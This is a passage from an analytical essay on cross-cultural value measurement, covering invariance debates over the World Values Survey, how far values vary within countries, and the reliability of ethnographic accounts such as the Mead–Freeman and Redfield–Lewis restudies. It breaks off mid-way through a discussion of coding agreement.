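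The two psychological questionnaires on values have mixed records. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, advises against comparing averages on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire across cultures because it has not reached scalar invariance, though the questionnaire has worked satisfactorily within some countries, including Japan and Russia. The review is more favourable to the 21 portraits, finding partial scalar invariance, in which enough of the questions match to allow a comparison, for every broad group of values except openness to change. Yet Strack and Dobewall found that the contrast between growth and protection nearly vanishes in Turkey. A national average can be comparable on one dimension of a theory even when another dimension barely appears in the answers.

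### Must an index of a culture's values pass?

The founders of the field never agreed on how much it matters whether a question measures the same thing everywhere. According to *Clusters of cultures*, Schwartz held that researchers should not compare cultures on values whose meaning differs between them. Hofstede instead compared IBM employees in similar jobs, which removes differences in occupation but not in language or in how people use a rating scale.

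Welzel and Inglehart rejected the tests more directly. Their 2015 paper, *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, argued that an index can completely lack coherence among individuals and still be powerful in comparisons of countries. For example, people who accept divorce might be no more likely than others in their own country to put free speech first, yet the countries where many people accept divorce might be the ones where many people put free speech first. Welzel and Inglehart held that researchers should not judge the second pattern by the first. They also thought that random error hides some of the individual correlations and that averaging removes the error. After Rudnev criticised their position, Welzel (2016) complained in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* that scholars preoccupied with internal coherence throw out measures that have strong and meaningful links to other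 things.

Welzel and Inglehart also argued that the tests are designed for the wrong kind of measure. In a *reflective* measure, the underlying value causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a *formative* measure, the thing measured is defined as the sum of the answers. A person's total alcohol consumption, for example, is the sum of beer, wine and spirits, and the total is meaningful whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. Welzel and Inglehart regard emancipative values as such a total. They would judge the index by how well it predicts other facts about societies, and they reported that their measures explain 60% to 80% of the variation in socioeconomic development, cultural legacies and institutional performance across about 100 countries.

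Sokolov disputes each part of this defence. In Welzel and Inglehart's own theory, prosperity changes what individuals want, and their actions then change institutions, so the theory needs a comparable measure of individuals' values. Averaging also doesn't remove errors shared by a whole country. If a translation raises every Egyptian's answer by half a point, the Egyptian average rises by half a point too.

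Such errors can also inflate the correlations meant to validate the index. When the same national habit affects two questions, countries' averages on both move together. Sokolov tested this by correcting the three items on divorce, abortion and homosexuality for measurement error. Their correlation with people's willingness to fight for their country weakened from −0.50 to −0.44, and their correlation with an index of effective democracy fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Both correlations remain substantial, so measurement error seems to exaggerate these relationships rather than create them.

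Sokolov also doubts that the index is formative. If a future survey dropped the questions about free speech and having a say, researchers would probably still estimate countries' scores from the remaining items. They would be treating the items as interchangeable signs of one value, which is the reflective view. Someone might still be able to defend the index as a total, however researchers use it. But a total also needs comparable parts, just as comparing two countries' alcohol consumption by counting glasses of wine requires glasses of the same size.

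An index can predict well even if some of its parts don't belong in it. In Sokolov's analysis, the full index explained about 69% of the variation in effective democracy, and two of its four groups of items, choice and equality, explained 66% by themselves. The questions about voice added nothing detectable once either of those groups was included.

Welzel and Inglehart concede that a low score shows how little emancipatory ideals appeal to people in a society, and that whether most of them want to be measured by those ideals is a separate question. Sokolov concludes that the index measures distance from a liberal standard. It could measure that distance accurately and still reveal little about what people in a low-scoring country value instead.

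### The arithmetic of closed scales

In 2021 Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues added a mathematical argument, which *Against the Mainstream* later restated, that countries with different averages on a scale with a fixed top and bottom will show non-invariance for purely arithmetical reasons. In an invented example, a hundred people in each of two countries say whether they accept divorce and whether they accept homosexuality. The questions mean the same in both countries, and nobody accepts homosexuality without also accepting divorce.

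| | Accept neither | Accept divorce only | Accept both | Correlation between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Second country | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.23 |

The correlation is low in the second country because very few people there accept homosexuality, so answers to that question vary too little to correlate strongly with answers about divorce. An ordinary factor analysis would find different loadings between the countries, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the questions mean different things. A failed test, on its own, therefore does not show that people understand a question differently.

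Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that statistical methods for this problem already exist. Models for ordered categories treat each answer as a sign of a continuous leaning and estimate how closely the leanings are related. In the invented example, they would estimate an equally strong relationship in both countries. This reply weakens the 2021 argument against tests that use such models, but not against the many tests that treat answers as ordinary numbers. Sokolov had already used an estimator for ordered categories, because nine of the index's twelve items have only a few possible answers. The arithmetic therefore probably doesn't explain all of the index's failure.

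Meuleman and colleagues also object that Welzel's side gave too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative. Their most damaging objection is that validation by prediction is circular when used to show that scores are comparable, because a correlation between countries' scores and their wealth is only informative if the scores already mean the same thing. For example, if people in poorer countries were more likely to agree with whatever an interviewer read out, they would score lower on the index's three equality items, where disagreeing raises the score. The index would then correlate with wealth even if attitudes to women were identical everywhere.

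Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) were more conciliatory in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*. They agreed that a narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, especially when the data violate the tests' assumptions. But they showed that scores can fit a theory's predictions and still contain systematic bias. Their evidence came from earlier research into intelligence and response styles, two simulations and the World Values Survey. Their survey example was the index built from the questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, the part that had passed Sokolov's test.

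Welzel and two of the 2021 co-authors answered both groups in *Against the Mainstream* (2023). They argued that the standard signs of non-invariance are inconclusive when countries' averages differ widely, and that non-invariance in their own index does no harm because the index predicts well. They have a good case for the first claim, at least against the ordinary version of the test. The second treats predictive success as validation, which their critics had already questioned, so repeating that the index predicts well does not answer the objection.

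### Simple averages and what they can support

Researchers still disagree, mostly over whether invariance should be a condition for comparing countries at all. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues argued in *The mismeasure of culture* that the standard came from concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, where a biased test can unfairly exclude someone, and that its assumptions seldom suit comparisons of societies. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on their article, accepts that invariance should not be a requirement but uses a simulation to question their alternative, which again relies on correlations with outside measures. In the simulation, shifts in intercepts could weaken, inflate or hide a correlation across countries, depending on whether the bias was in the same direction as the value or the opposite one. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* proposes that researchers look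 for the causes of non-invariance and include them in their models. For the divorce question, that could mean finding out what kind of divorce people in each country imagine when they answer.

In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) examined how much the corrections change in practice. Between 2002 and 2024, 546,954 respondents in 39 countries answered questions about trust in other people and in political institutions. Bratt compared simple national averages with scores from *alignment*, a method that adjusts for differences in loadings and intercepts. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98 or higher in every round, so the adjustment hardly changed the order of the countries. However, the simple averages made the results look more certain than they were. For trust in other people, countries' margins of error overlapped less often than they did with the adjusted scores.

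These results are reassuring for anyone who wants to rank countries, but they come from Europe and concern trust. Moral questions asked worldwide involve wider differences of language and religion. The two kinds of score can also agree closely even when both are distorted in the same way. Bratt examined one such case from the COVID-19 pandemic, when nine of the 31 countries in one round replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires. This probably lowered reported trust, because respondents no longer had an interviewer to impress. Bratt concluded that passing an invariance test does not guarantee equivalent measurements. The World Values Survey has the same problem when it compares postal answers from Japan with face-to-face answers from Egypt.

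Germany scores higher than Egypt on divorce by more than a quarter of the scale's full range. If differences in response style are usually modest, they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though a bad translation might add to their effect. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two countries with different languages is much weaker evidence of different values, however small the sampling error.

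Changes within one country are easier to interpret, because the language and answering habits usually stay much the same. Bratt found that measurement was far more consistent over time within countries than between them. When the trust questions were analysed together, more than a fifth of the loadings and intercepts were inconsistent in only two of 31 countries. If the same holds for moral questions, and Pew asked about divorce in the same way both times, the fall in Kenyan disapproval of divorce is better evidence of a change in values than a gap of similar size between Kenya and another country would be of a difference in values.

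## How much people in one country disagree

Even if the whole gap between German and Egyptian answers about divorce reflects a real difference in values, many Egyptians are more permissive than many Germans. In the raw World Values Survey counts, the averages are 2.4 points apart, but a randomly chosen Egyptian gives a more permissive answer than a randomly chosen German about one time in five. Some researchers conclude from overlaps like this that countries are the wrong units for describing culture. Others think disagreement among people in the same country has little to do with what a culture is.

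### The share of variation between countries

Researchers measure the overlap with the *intraclass correlation*. They pool the answers from all the countries and calculate the *variance*, which is the average squared distance of an answer from the overall mean. Part of this variance arises because the countries' averages differ, and the rest because people differ from their own country's average. Then

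intraclass correlation = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

The result is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if people within each country always agree and the countries differ. It equals the correlation between the answers of two people drawn at random from the same country, which explains the name.

In Pew's polls, 65% of Indians and 4% of Swedes called divorce morally unacceptable. In a pool of equal numbers of Indians and Swedes, differences between the two countries would account for about 41% of the variance in answers. This share, called the intraclass correlation, is very high, and adding countries with intermediate views would lower it. It therefore depends on which countries the researchers include.

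Survey errors can raise or lower the measured share of variance that lies between countries. Misheard questions and passing moods lower it by adding to the variance within countries. If they made up half of all the variance in a survey, a measured share of 10% between countries would correspond to 20% of the variance in people's actual values. Errors shared by a whole country, such as those caused by a strict translation, can raise the measured share.

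A low intraclass correlation makes it hard to predict one person's answer from his or her country, but it hardly affects the reliability of a national average. Suppose 10% of the variance lies between countries and a team interviews 1,000 people in each. The reliability of a country's average is

(1,000 × 0.1) / (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 100 / 100.9 ≈ 0.99

so a second survey would put the countries in almost the same order. Now take two countries, one with an average one standard deviation above the mean of all the countries and the other equally far below it, and pick one person at random from each. If the total variance is 1, countries' averages have a standard deviation of √0.1 ≈ 0.32, so these two averages are about 0.63 apart. The difference between the two people varies around 0.63 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.9) ≈ 1.34. If answers follow a normal distribution, the person from the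 higher country scores higher only about 68% of the time. Tossing a coin would pick the higher scorer 50% of the time.

| Variance between countries | Reliability of an average of 1,000 people | Chance that the person from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.910 | 56% |
| 4% | 0.977 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.991 | 68% |
| 20% | 0.996 | 76% |
| 50% | 0.999 | 92% |

Inferring an individual's values from a country's average is known as the *ecological fallacy*, and an AI benchmark that labels a single answer "Egyptian" encourages the same mistake. In *Fashion Founded on a Flaw*, McSweeney (2013) accuses Hofstede's followers of a more extreme version, in which national culture determines what people do regardless of other influences or their own choices.

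### Which values do compatriots share?

Many definitions of culture require that the members of a group share it. On such a definition, a value belongs to a national culture only if compatriots largely agree about it and people in other countries see it differently. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked for values of this kind in three datasets, each of which used a different questionnaire:

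- 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries
- 84,887 people from representative World Values Survey samples in 62 countries

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important, so these values do little to distinguish cultures. Only conformity values showed a pattern that made them good candidates for values shared within a culture. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out response styles and reference-group effects as explanations, and concluded that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values.

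Schwartz and Bardi (2001) had already found a similar consensus in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*. They compared the average rankings of ten values in samples from 13 nations, and then among schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) consistently ranked highest, while power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the ranking across all cultures.

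People can share such broad priorities, just as they can share a belief in justice, and still disagree sharply about particular acts. The intraclass correlation also cannot distinguish a value that people agree on in every country from one that they disagree on in every country. It might be 5% for kindness, because nearly everyone in every country rates it highly, and also 5% for tradition, because every country has people who revere it and people who ignore it. To tell these cases apart, researchers also need to report how widely answers vary within each country.

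### Eighty per cent within countries

The best-known estimate of variation within countries comes from research on work. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, collected 558 studies that used Hofstede's four dimensions or close equivalents. Depending on the dimension, 16% to 21% of the variance lay between countries and about 80% lay within them. Taras and colleagues argue that country can stand for culture only if people within a country differ little and countries differ a lot, and that these results meet neither condition.

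Hofstede's dimensions concern work, so the estimate can't be carried over to abortion or divorce. It also doesn't describe differences between individuals, because the studies reported averages. A survey of 200 Turkish managers, for instance, would have contributed one number for each dimension. The 80% measures how much groups in the same country, such as managers and students, differed from one another. Averaging removed most of the disagreement inside each group, so country probably accounts for a smaller share of the differences between individuals. Older analyses of Hofstede's IBM data fit this expectation. Hofstede reported that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in employees' answers, and a later re-analysis put it at 1% to 7%. But these employees worked for the same company, and they may have differed less than their compatriots did.

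Taras and colleagues also grouped people in other ways. Seven categories of occupation accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, far more than 32 countries and regions did. The researchers suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a builder a few blocks away. Levels of economic freedom also accounted for nearly half of the variance, but this result is harder to interpret. A country has only one level of economic freedom at a time, so in principle grouping people by it cannot separate them better than grouping them by country and year. Its apparent advantage over grouping by country may come from changes over time, or from pooling some countries, such as the Arab states, into single regions.

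### Culture as a pressure on everyone

Schwartz gave a different answer in 2014, three years after his study with Fischer. On his account, culture is a pressure outside individuals, which everyone in a society meets in laws, schools, customs and other people's expectations. Each person's values reflect this pressure as well as temperament, upbringing and luck. Researchers can't observe the pressure directly, but they can estimate it by averaging many people's values, just as an examiner estimates a candidate's aptitude by averaging the results of many test questions. A candidate may misread one question and guess another correctly, but over fifty questions such accidents largely cancel out.

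The analogy is mathematically exact. Psychologists calculate the reliability of a test with the formula above, replacing the number of people with the number of questions and the intraclass correlation with the average correlation between questions. Questions that correlate at only 0.1 still give a reliable total if there are enough of them. Schwartz's account therefore only requires compatriots to resemble each other a little more than they resemble foreigners, even if they don't agree much.

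There is some evidence that the averages capture more than a sum of private opinions. *What Kinds of Value Motives* cites 2011 research by Vauclair and Fischer in which countries' average value ratings predicted individuals' moral attitudes. We would expect this result if people respond to social pressure, but it could also arise because average values correlate with something else that affects moral attitudes, such as a country's wealth.

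The analogy is weakest where a society is split into camps. Imagine two islands where people rate divorce from 1 to 10. On the moderate island, half the people answer 5 and half answer 6. On the divided island, the half who belong to a strict church answer 1 and the rest answer 10. Both islands average 5.5. With 1,000 interviews on the divided island, the margin of error would be only about 0.3, so repeated surveys would give nearly the same average. But nobody there holds a view close to 5.5, and the number doesn't seem to represent any social pressure either, since church members and their neighbours face opposite expectations. Averaging cancels out their differences even though these aren't accidents, as a misread question would be.

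*A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) points out that cross-cultural research has no tradition of showing that a country's inhabitants are consistent enough with one another to justify an average. Researchers seldom check people for consistency the way they check test questions. If half the questions in a test ranked candidates in one order and the other half in the reverse order, a psychologist would conclude that the test measured two things and would report two scores.

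Comparing national averages can also mislead when countries are divided into camps. Suppose that in each of two countries, devout people give divorce an average of 3 and secular people give it an average of 8. If 70% of people are devout in one country and 30% in the other, the national averages are 4.5 and 6.5, even though devout people are equally strict in both countries and secular people equally permissive. Schwartz could reply that culture determines how many people are devout. Perhaps it does, but an average of 4.5 might reflect mild pressure on everybody or strong pressure that affected only some people, and we can't tell which from the average.

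Before averaging a country's survey answers, researchers can check whether respondents fall into camps. Sokolov (2015) proposes a two-step procedure in *Attitudinal Polarization Measurement Through (Ordered) Latent Class Analysis*. *Latent class analysis* first sorts respondents into a few types by their patterns of answers. The analyst then uses the number of people in each type to calculate how polarised each country is. Sokolov tried the procedure on European Values Study data. Anthropologists have a separate test for whether each camp has its own shared set of answers.

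### Describing a country by its mix of people

Another way to avoid the problem is to describe a culture by how many people of each type it contains. In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013) used latent class analysis to sort people in 33 European countries into six types, based on their answers to Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. The journal version (2016) covers 29 countries and has five types, so the number depends partly on the data and the analyst's choices. All the countries were internally diverse, and most were likely to contain some people of every type. The type that most strongly favoured openness over conservation, and concern for others over self-interest, was more common in Nordic and Western European countries than in Mediterranean and post-communist ones.

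Witte and colleagues take the types from Schwartz's theory instead. The theory arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. It predicts that someone who prizes stimulation above all will also care about the neighbouring values, hedonism and self-direction, and will care least about tradition, conformity and security. Each value thus has an ideal profile, a complete ranking of the ten with that value on top.

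Averaging people's value rankings can hide their priorities. The ideal profiles for conformity and stimulation are nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.94. Averaging the two rankings gives all ten values a rank between 5 and 6.25, which would describe a person with hardly any priorities.

To avoid this, Witte and colleagues correlated each respondent's ratings with all ten ideal profiles and assigned the respondent to the closest one. They left people unclassified if no correlation reached 0.5. They then counted the types in 30 countries, using the European Social Survey's rounds for 2012 and 2014. These are some of their percentages for 2014:

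| Leading value | Sweden | Germany | Poland | Lithuania | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 31.4 | 27.7 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Benevolence | 20.9 | 20.2 | 26.5 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| Self-direction | 18.2 | 12.1 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Conformity or tradition | 4.3 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| One of the other five | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 24.7 | 14.2 |
| Unclassified | 18.7 | 28.6 | 25.8 | 41.3 | 53.0 |

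Each of the ten types included less than a third of respondents in every one of the 30 countries. The table also shows differences that a single conservatism score would obscure. Conformity and tradition are common leading values in both Poland and Lithuania, but over a quarter of Poles put benevolence first, compared with 7% of Lithuanians.

The unclassified people are a serious problem for this method, since they made up about 30% of all respondents and 54% of Israelis in 2012. Some may have answered carelessly, and others may combine values that the theory treats as opposed, such as power and universalism. A threshold stricter than 0.5 would leave even more people unclassified. The shares can also be unstable. In Portugal, the share of universalists rose from 7.8% to 17.0% between the two rounds, which is far too much to be sampling error and surprisingly fast for a change in basic values.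 In Poland, their share barely changed.

Witte and colleagues then condensed these percentages into rankings, which lose much of the detail. Benevolence ranks second in both Estonia and Hungary, although it was the leading value of 26% of Estonians and only 10% of Hungarians. They extracted two dimensions from the rankings, but countries that scored high on one tended to score low on the other, with a correlation of −0.92. The countries therefore lie close to a single line, with Scandinavia and Iceland at one end and former communist countries at the other. Average values would probably have put them in a similar order. The percentages are more informative than the dimensions, and researchers can provide the same kind of detail for a single moral question just by publishing how many people chose each answer.

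### The case for nations

In *On “Nationology”* (2021), Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues defend the nation as a unit of analysis. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so a focus on individual differences contradicts the concept. They compare national culture to a gravitational field that draws individuals towards a central tendency. Like Welzel's defence of the index of emancipative values, their argument relies on averaging to remove random variation, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation". When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, differences between nations accounted for most of the remaining variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groupings added almost nothing.

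Town averages can cluster by country even when individuals disagree widely. Suppose that 10% of the variance in a survey lies between countries, 3% between towns in the same country and 87% between people in the same town. If researchers average the answers of 100 people in each town, the variance due to individuals shrinks from 0.87 to 0.0087 of the original total. Countries then account for 0.10 out of 0.1387, or 72%, of the variance between town averages. The 72% helps in judging whether towns resemble others in their own country, but not how far the people in a town agree.

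Michael Minkov and Hofstede published an earlier defence in 2012. They used *cluster analysis*, which groups units with similar scores, to see whether 299 regions in 28 countries would group with others in the same country. In sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew borders with little regard for language or culture, 58 of the 64 regions did.

Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, objects that regional averages can hide differences between peoples. If two regions have the same mix of two peoples, both will match the national average, however much the peoples disagree. Van Pinxteren therefore grouped respondents to the 2014 and 2015 Afrobarometer survey by ethnic community or home language. Of 187 such groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 (67%) clustered with others in their own country, compared with Minkov and Hofstede's 91% for regions.

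The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. Afrobarometer mostly asks about democracy and governance, so compatriots' answers may be more alike than their moral values because they live under the same government. Small samples could instead make groups look more different than they are, since some groups had only about 50 respondents and chance could move their averages. Chance may also explain why the Bemba of Zambia clustered with the Igbo of Nigeria, who live thousands of kilometres away. Other cross-border clusters are more plausible, such as the Adja and Fon of Benin with the Ewe, Mina and Ouatchi of neighbouring Togo, who speak related languages.

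Regions within a country can pass similar tests. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* used World Values Survey questions to study 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions. The regions differed along a dimension of individualism and collectivism much like the one between nations, and this dimension was likewise related to wealth. By this standard, Russian regions are meaningful cultural units too, so passing the test doesn't show that a nation is the only sensible unit or the best one.

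Van Pinxteren's results suggest that a national average is more useful in some countries than in others. All nine groups in Botswana clustered together, as did all twelve in Liberia, so a national average hides little of the difference between groups there. Zambia's four groups fell into four separate clusters, and no cluster contained more than three of Uganda's fourteen groups.

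## What ethnographic accounts show and how far they can be checked

Some of the peoples in van Pinxteren's African data had only about 50 respondents, too few for a dependable average. An ethnographer may interview fewer people than that and still write a book-length description of a people's moral code. That description depends more on months of watching what people do when someone breaks a rule than on the number of interviews.

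### How a fieldworker arrives at a moral code

After some months in a community, an ethnographer is familiar enough that people stop behaving as they would for a guest. The ethnographer also sees the same people in different situations. For example, a man who condemns divorce in an interview may, three months later, take in a divorced sister and her children without complaint.

Disputes are especially informative, because people then have to say which rule someone has broken and decide what to do about it. In the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, everyone told the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski that sex between members of the same clan was horrifying. After a youth named Kima'i jumped to his death from a palm tree, Malinowski learned that Kima'i had been having an affair with a cousin from his own clan. People had known and disapproved, but had done nothing until a rival publicly accused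 him. Malinowski concluded in *Crime and Custom in Savage Society* (1926) that Trobrianders would overlook such an affair if the couple were discreet, something a questionnaire would not have shown.

Interviews let ethnographers ask about situations that did not arise during their stay. World Values Survey interviewers must read each question as written, but an ethnographer can change the questions. If a woman says that divorce is wrong, the ethnographer can ask whether she would blame a wife for leaving a drunkard, who would object, and whether anyone nearby has done it. The answers help establish how far the rule extends, but they are hard to count because no two informants will have answered quite the same questions.

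The fieldworker must also work out what the local moral words mean. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) quotes an ethnography of the Orokaiva of New Guinea, whose word *igege* might mean "moral law" or "moral prohibition". The ethnographer worked out its meaning by collecting examples of what it covered, which included stealing a man's vegetables, canoes or spears, taking over his fishing rights, and borrowing his dog to hunt. An ethnographer can keep revising a translation throughout the fieldwork, whereas a survey translator has to find an equivalent for "justifiable" before the first interview.

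Fieldwork can also uncover values that a survey has no question about. In one Greek village described in the same collection of passages, people assumed that nobody, not even a brother, could be impartial when his own interests were involved, so they drew lots. These villagers would probably say yes if asked whether fairness matters, and so would people who trust a brother to divide things evenly, even though the two groups expect different things of a good man.

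### Brandt among the Hopi, Ladd among the Navajo

Brandt published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954, and Ladd's book on the Navajo followed in 1957. As philosophers, both pressed people for their reasons as well as their rules. Some Hopis remarked that Brandt's questions were hard.

Brandt's best-known finding is that Hopi adults did not object when children caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds often died. Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death. He found none, and concluded that the Hopi attitude to animal suffering probably differed from his own at the most basic level. Defenders of descriptive relativism demand this kind of case-by-case work from critics who attribute moral disagreements to differences of factual belief. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objected in 1997 that Brandt could not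 show that he and the Hopis understood the situation in the same way. That objection is hard to answer, but it would apply to almost any comparison of two societies.

For *The Structure of a Moral Code*, Ladd relied on a handful of Navajos near Ramah, New Mexico, above all one respected elder. He concluded that their ethics was largely prudential, meaning that a Navajo had reason to help others and avoid theft because each person's welfare depended on everyone else's, and anyone who started trouble with the neighbours would sooner or later suffer for it. Readers can check this reconstruction against the complete transcript of Ladd's field notes, which he printed in an appendix. They cannot learn from it what other Navajos would have said, so the account may describe the philosophy of one thoughtful old man rather than the moral code of the Navajo. Anthropologists later developed a statistical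 model for judging how far a set of informants share their answers.

Ladd reported that Navajos recognised no moral obligation to reciprocate, and recalled one who thanked him by saying "you can do it again some day". Another ethnographer, James Downs, contradicted him on this central point in 1972, reporting that Navajos believed they must repay every debt and were reluctant to accept a favour without making some return. Alfano and colleagues list the contradiction among the apparent counter-examples to their own theory.

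The two men may have disagreed partly because they worked in different communities at different times. Downs also said that strict repayment applied mainly outside close relatives, and Ladd's informants may have been thinking of kin. But the two accounts agree on much of the behaviour. Ladd accepted that Navajos who had received help often gave help later, but held that they saw this as a new act of goodwill rather than repayment of a debt. Both observers could therefore have watched the same exchange and still disagreed about what it meant to the people involved.

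Anthropologists who share an informant may still end up with different notes. *Two Anthropologists-The Same Informant* reproduces a letter in which the anthropologist Elsie Clews Parsons told a colleague that their joint notes were "bound to show many discrepancies" because of the psychological make-up of their informant, Abeita.

### Restudies in Samoa and Mexico

Researchers test the reliability of a survey question by asking it again. The nearest equivalent in ethnography is a restudy, in which a second anthropologist goes to the same society. Restudies are uncommon, and according to an essay in Rozenberg Quarterly, anthropologists typically debate what findings imply rather than the findings themselves. A restudy is also an imperfect test, because the second anthropologist arrives later, talks to different people, and may work on a different island, and any of these differences could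 explain a disagreement.

| | Samoa | Tepoztlán, Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| First study | Margaret Mead, 1925–26 | Robert Redfield, 1926–27 |
| Second study | Derek Freeman, from 1940 | Oscar Lewis, from 1943 |
| Place | Mead mostly on Ta'ū, in American Samoa; Freeman in Western Samoa | The same village |
| Main informants | Mead: adolescent girls. Freeman: chiefs and other adults | Redfield: a small number of villagers. Lewis: many families, with a team of assistants |
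| First account | Relaxed adolescence, with some premarital sex | A harmonious, well-integrated community |
| Second account | Closely guarded virginity and frequent conflict | Distrust, envy and factions |

Mead's *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928) made her famous. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Margaret Mead’s good name, redeemed*, she described girls who had premarital sex with comparatively little guilt, and suggested this as an alternative to the prim standards of 1920s America. Freeman's *Margaret Mead and Samoa* (1983), published five years after Mead's death, argued that Samoans prized virginity and punished girls who lost it.

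Differences of period and place may explain some of the disagreement between Mead and Freeman. Freeman thought that the islands shared one culture, which had changed little. But *The “Fateful Hoaxing” of Margaret Mead* (Shankman, 2013) reports that the custom of high-ranking chiefs appointing a *taupou*, or ceremonial virgin, was already in marked decline when Mead arrived. By 1926 only one *taupou* remained in the Manu'a group, which includes Ta'ū. Both descriptions could also be partly right, because a society can hold up an ideal that many of its members ignore. The chiefs Freeman spoke to were well placed to explain the ideal of virginity, while the girls Mead spoke to knew what they and their friends did. Mead's own table records relations with men for only about half of the 25 older girls in her sample, which supports a more moderate picture than some of her prose gives.

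Freeman preferred an explanation based on what Mead's informants had told her. In 1987 a Samoan official interviewed that last *taupou*, Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, who was then 86. She said that she and a friend had joked when Mead asked what they did at night, and had not realised that Mead believed them. Freeman called her Mead's principal informant, dated the joke to 13 March 1926, and concluded that it had misled anthropologists for decades.

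Shankman then read all three interviews that Freeman had commissioned or attended between 1987 and 1993. They ran to more than 140 handwritten pages, and Freeman had published less than one page of them. When asked directly, Fa'apua'a said that Mead had not asked her about her own sexual conduct or that of adolescent girls. She had lived across the island from Mead for much of the fieldwork, and remembered working as an informant at Mead's residence only once. The anthropologist Martin Orans had already searched Mead's field materials and found no information that he could trace to Fa'apua'a.

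This is strong evidence against the hoax claim, because it comes from Mead's notes as well as from an old woman's memory of events more than sixty years earlier. It does not show that Mead described Samoa correctly, and Orans judged her broadest claims too vague to test. Freeman's record as an observer does not settle whether she was right either. He said he went to Samoa in 1940 as a follower of Mead and changed his mind because of what he saw there, but Shankman, who interviewed him, questions this account in *Derek Freeman and Margaret Mead*.

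The dispute over Tepoztlán is easier to analyse, because Redfield and Lewis studied the same village. Lewis considered whether the village had changed in the seventeen years between their studies. A new road had made it less isolated, and its population had grown. But Lewis concluded from records and older villagers' memories that Tepoztlán had violence and bitter political factions in the 1920s too. Redfield had reason to know about them, since armed men raided the village during his stay and he moved his family to Mexico City. Change in the village therefore explains little of the difference between the two accounts.

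Lewis's larger team reached more families, and his questions led the families to talk about quarrels, land and poverty. Redfield accepted much of this, and wrote in 1955 that the question behind his own book was what the villagers enjoyed, while the question behind Lewis's was what they suffered from. George Foster, who had worked in another Mexican village, argued in 1960 that the kind of distrust Lewis described was common among peasants, though other anthropologists disagreed. Most later readers have taken the case as evidence of how much an ethnographic account depends on the observer.

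It is less clear that Redfield and Lewis disagreed about the villagers' moral values, because "harmonious" and "distrustful" describe how people get along. People may prize cooperation and still envy their neighbours, and villagers who often quarrel may also judge each other by demanding standards. A restudy can check a narrower claim much more easily, such as one about what a village court does to a man who deserts his wife.

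### Turning ethnographies into data

A single ethnography cannot show whether a value exists everywhere, so researchers turn descriptions of many societies into numbers. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) is one of the most fully documented examples.

They set out to test a theory that Curry calls morality-as-cooperation. According to the theory, moral rules are solutions to recurring problems in which people can all gain by cooperating. Game theory distinguishes several such problems, so there should be several kinds of moral rule. For example, two people who both want a field can avoid a fight if they respect whoever had it first, which would explain rules about property. The theory predicts that seven forms of cooperation will count as morally good wherever they occur:

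- helping kin
- helping one's group
- returning favours and avenging injuries
- being brave
- respecting superiors
- dividing disputed resources
- respecting others' property

Curry and colleagues drew on the Human Relations Area Files, an archive founded at Yale whose staff index ethnographies paragraph by paragraph. They used the archive's sample of 60 societies, chosen at random within regions. To be eligible, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language must have stayed there for over a year.

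Spreading the sample around the world also reduces what anthropologists call *Galton's problem*. If ten neighbouring peoples all adopted a rule from the same empire, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not completely solve the problem and recommend newer statistical methods that correct for borrowing in larger samples.

The researchers then collected every paragraph that the archive's indexers had labelled "Ethics" or "Norms", and searched the rest by keyword. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. The oldest source dated from 1704 and half were published by 1967, so much of the evidence describes societies as they were generations ago.

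Curry and Mullins then read each paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. This rule made coding simpler, but an anthropologist can use the phrase "property rights" to describe who owns the livestock without reporting that people consider it good to respect ownership.

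A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with *Cohen's kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

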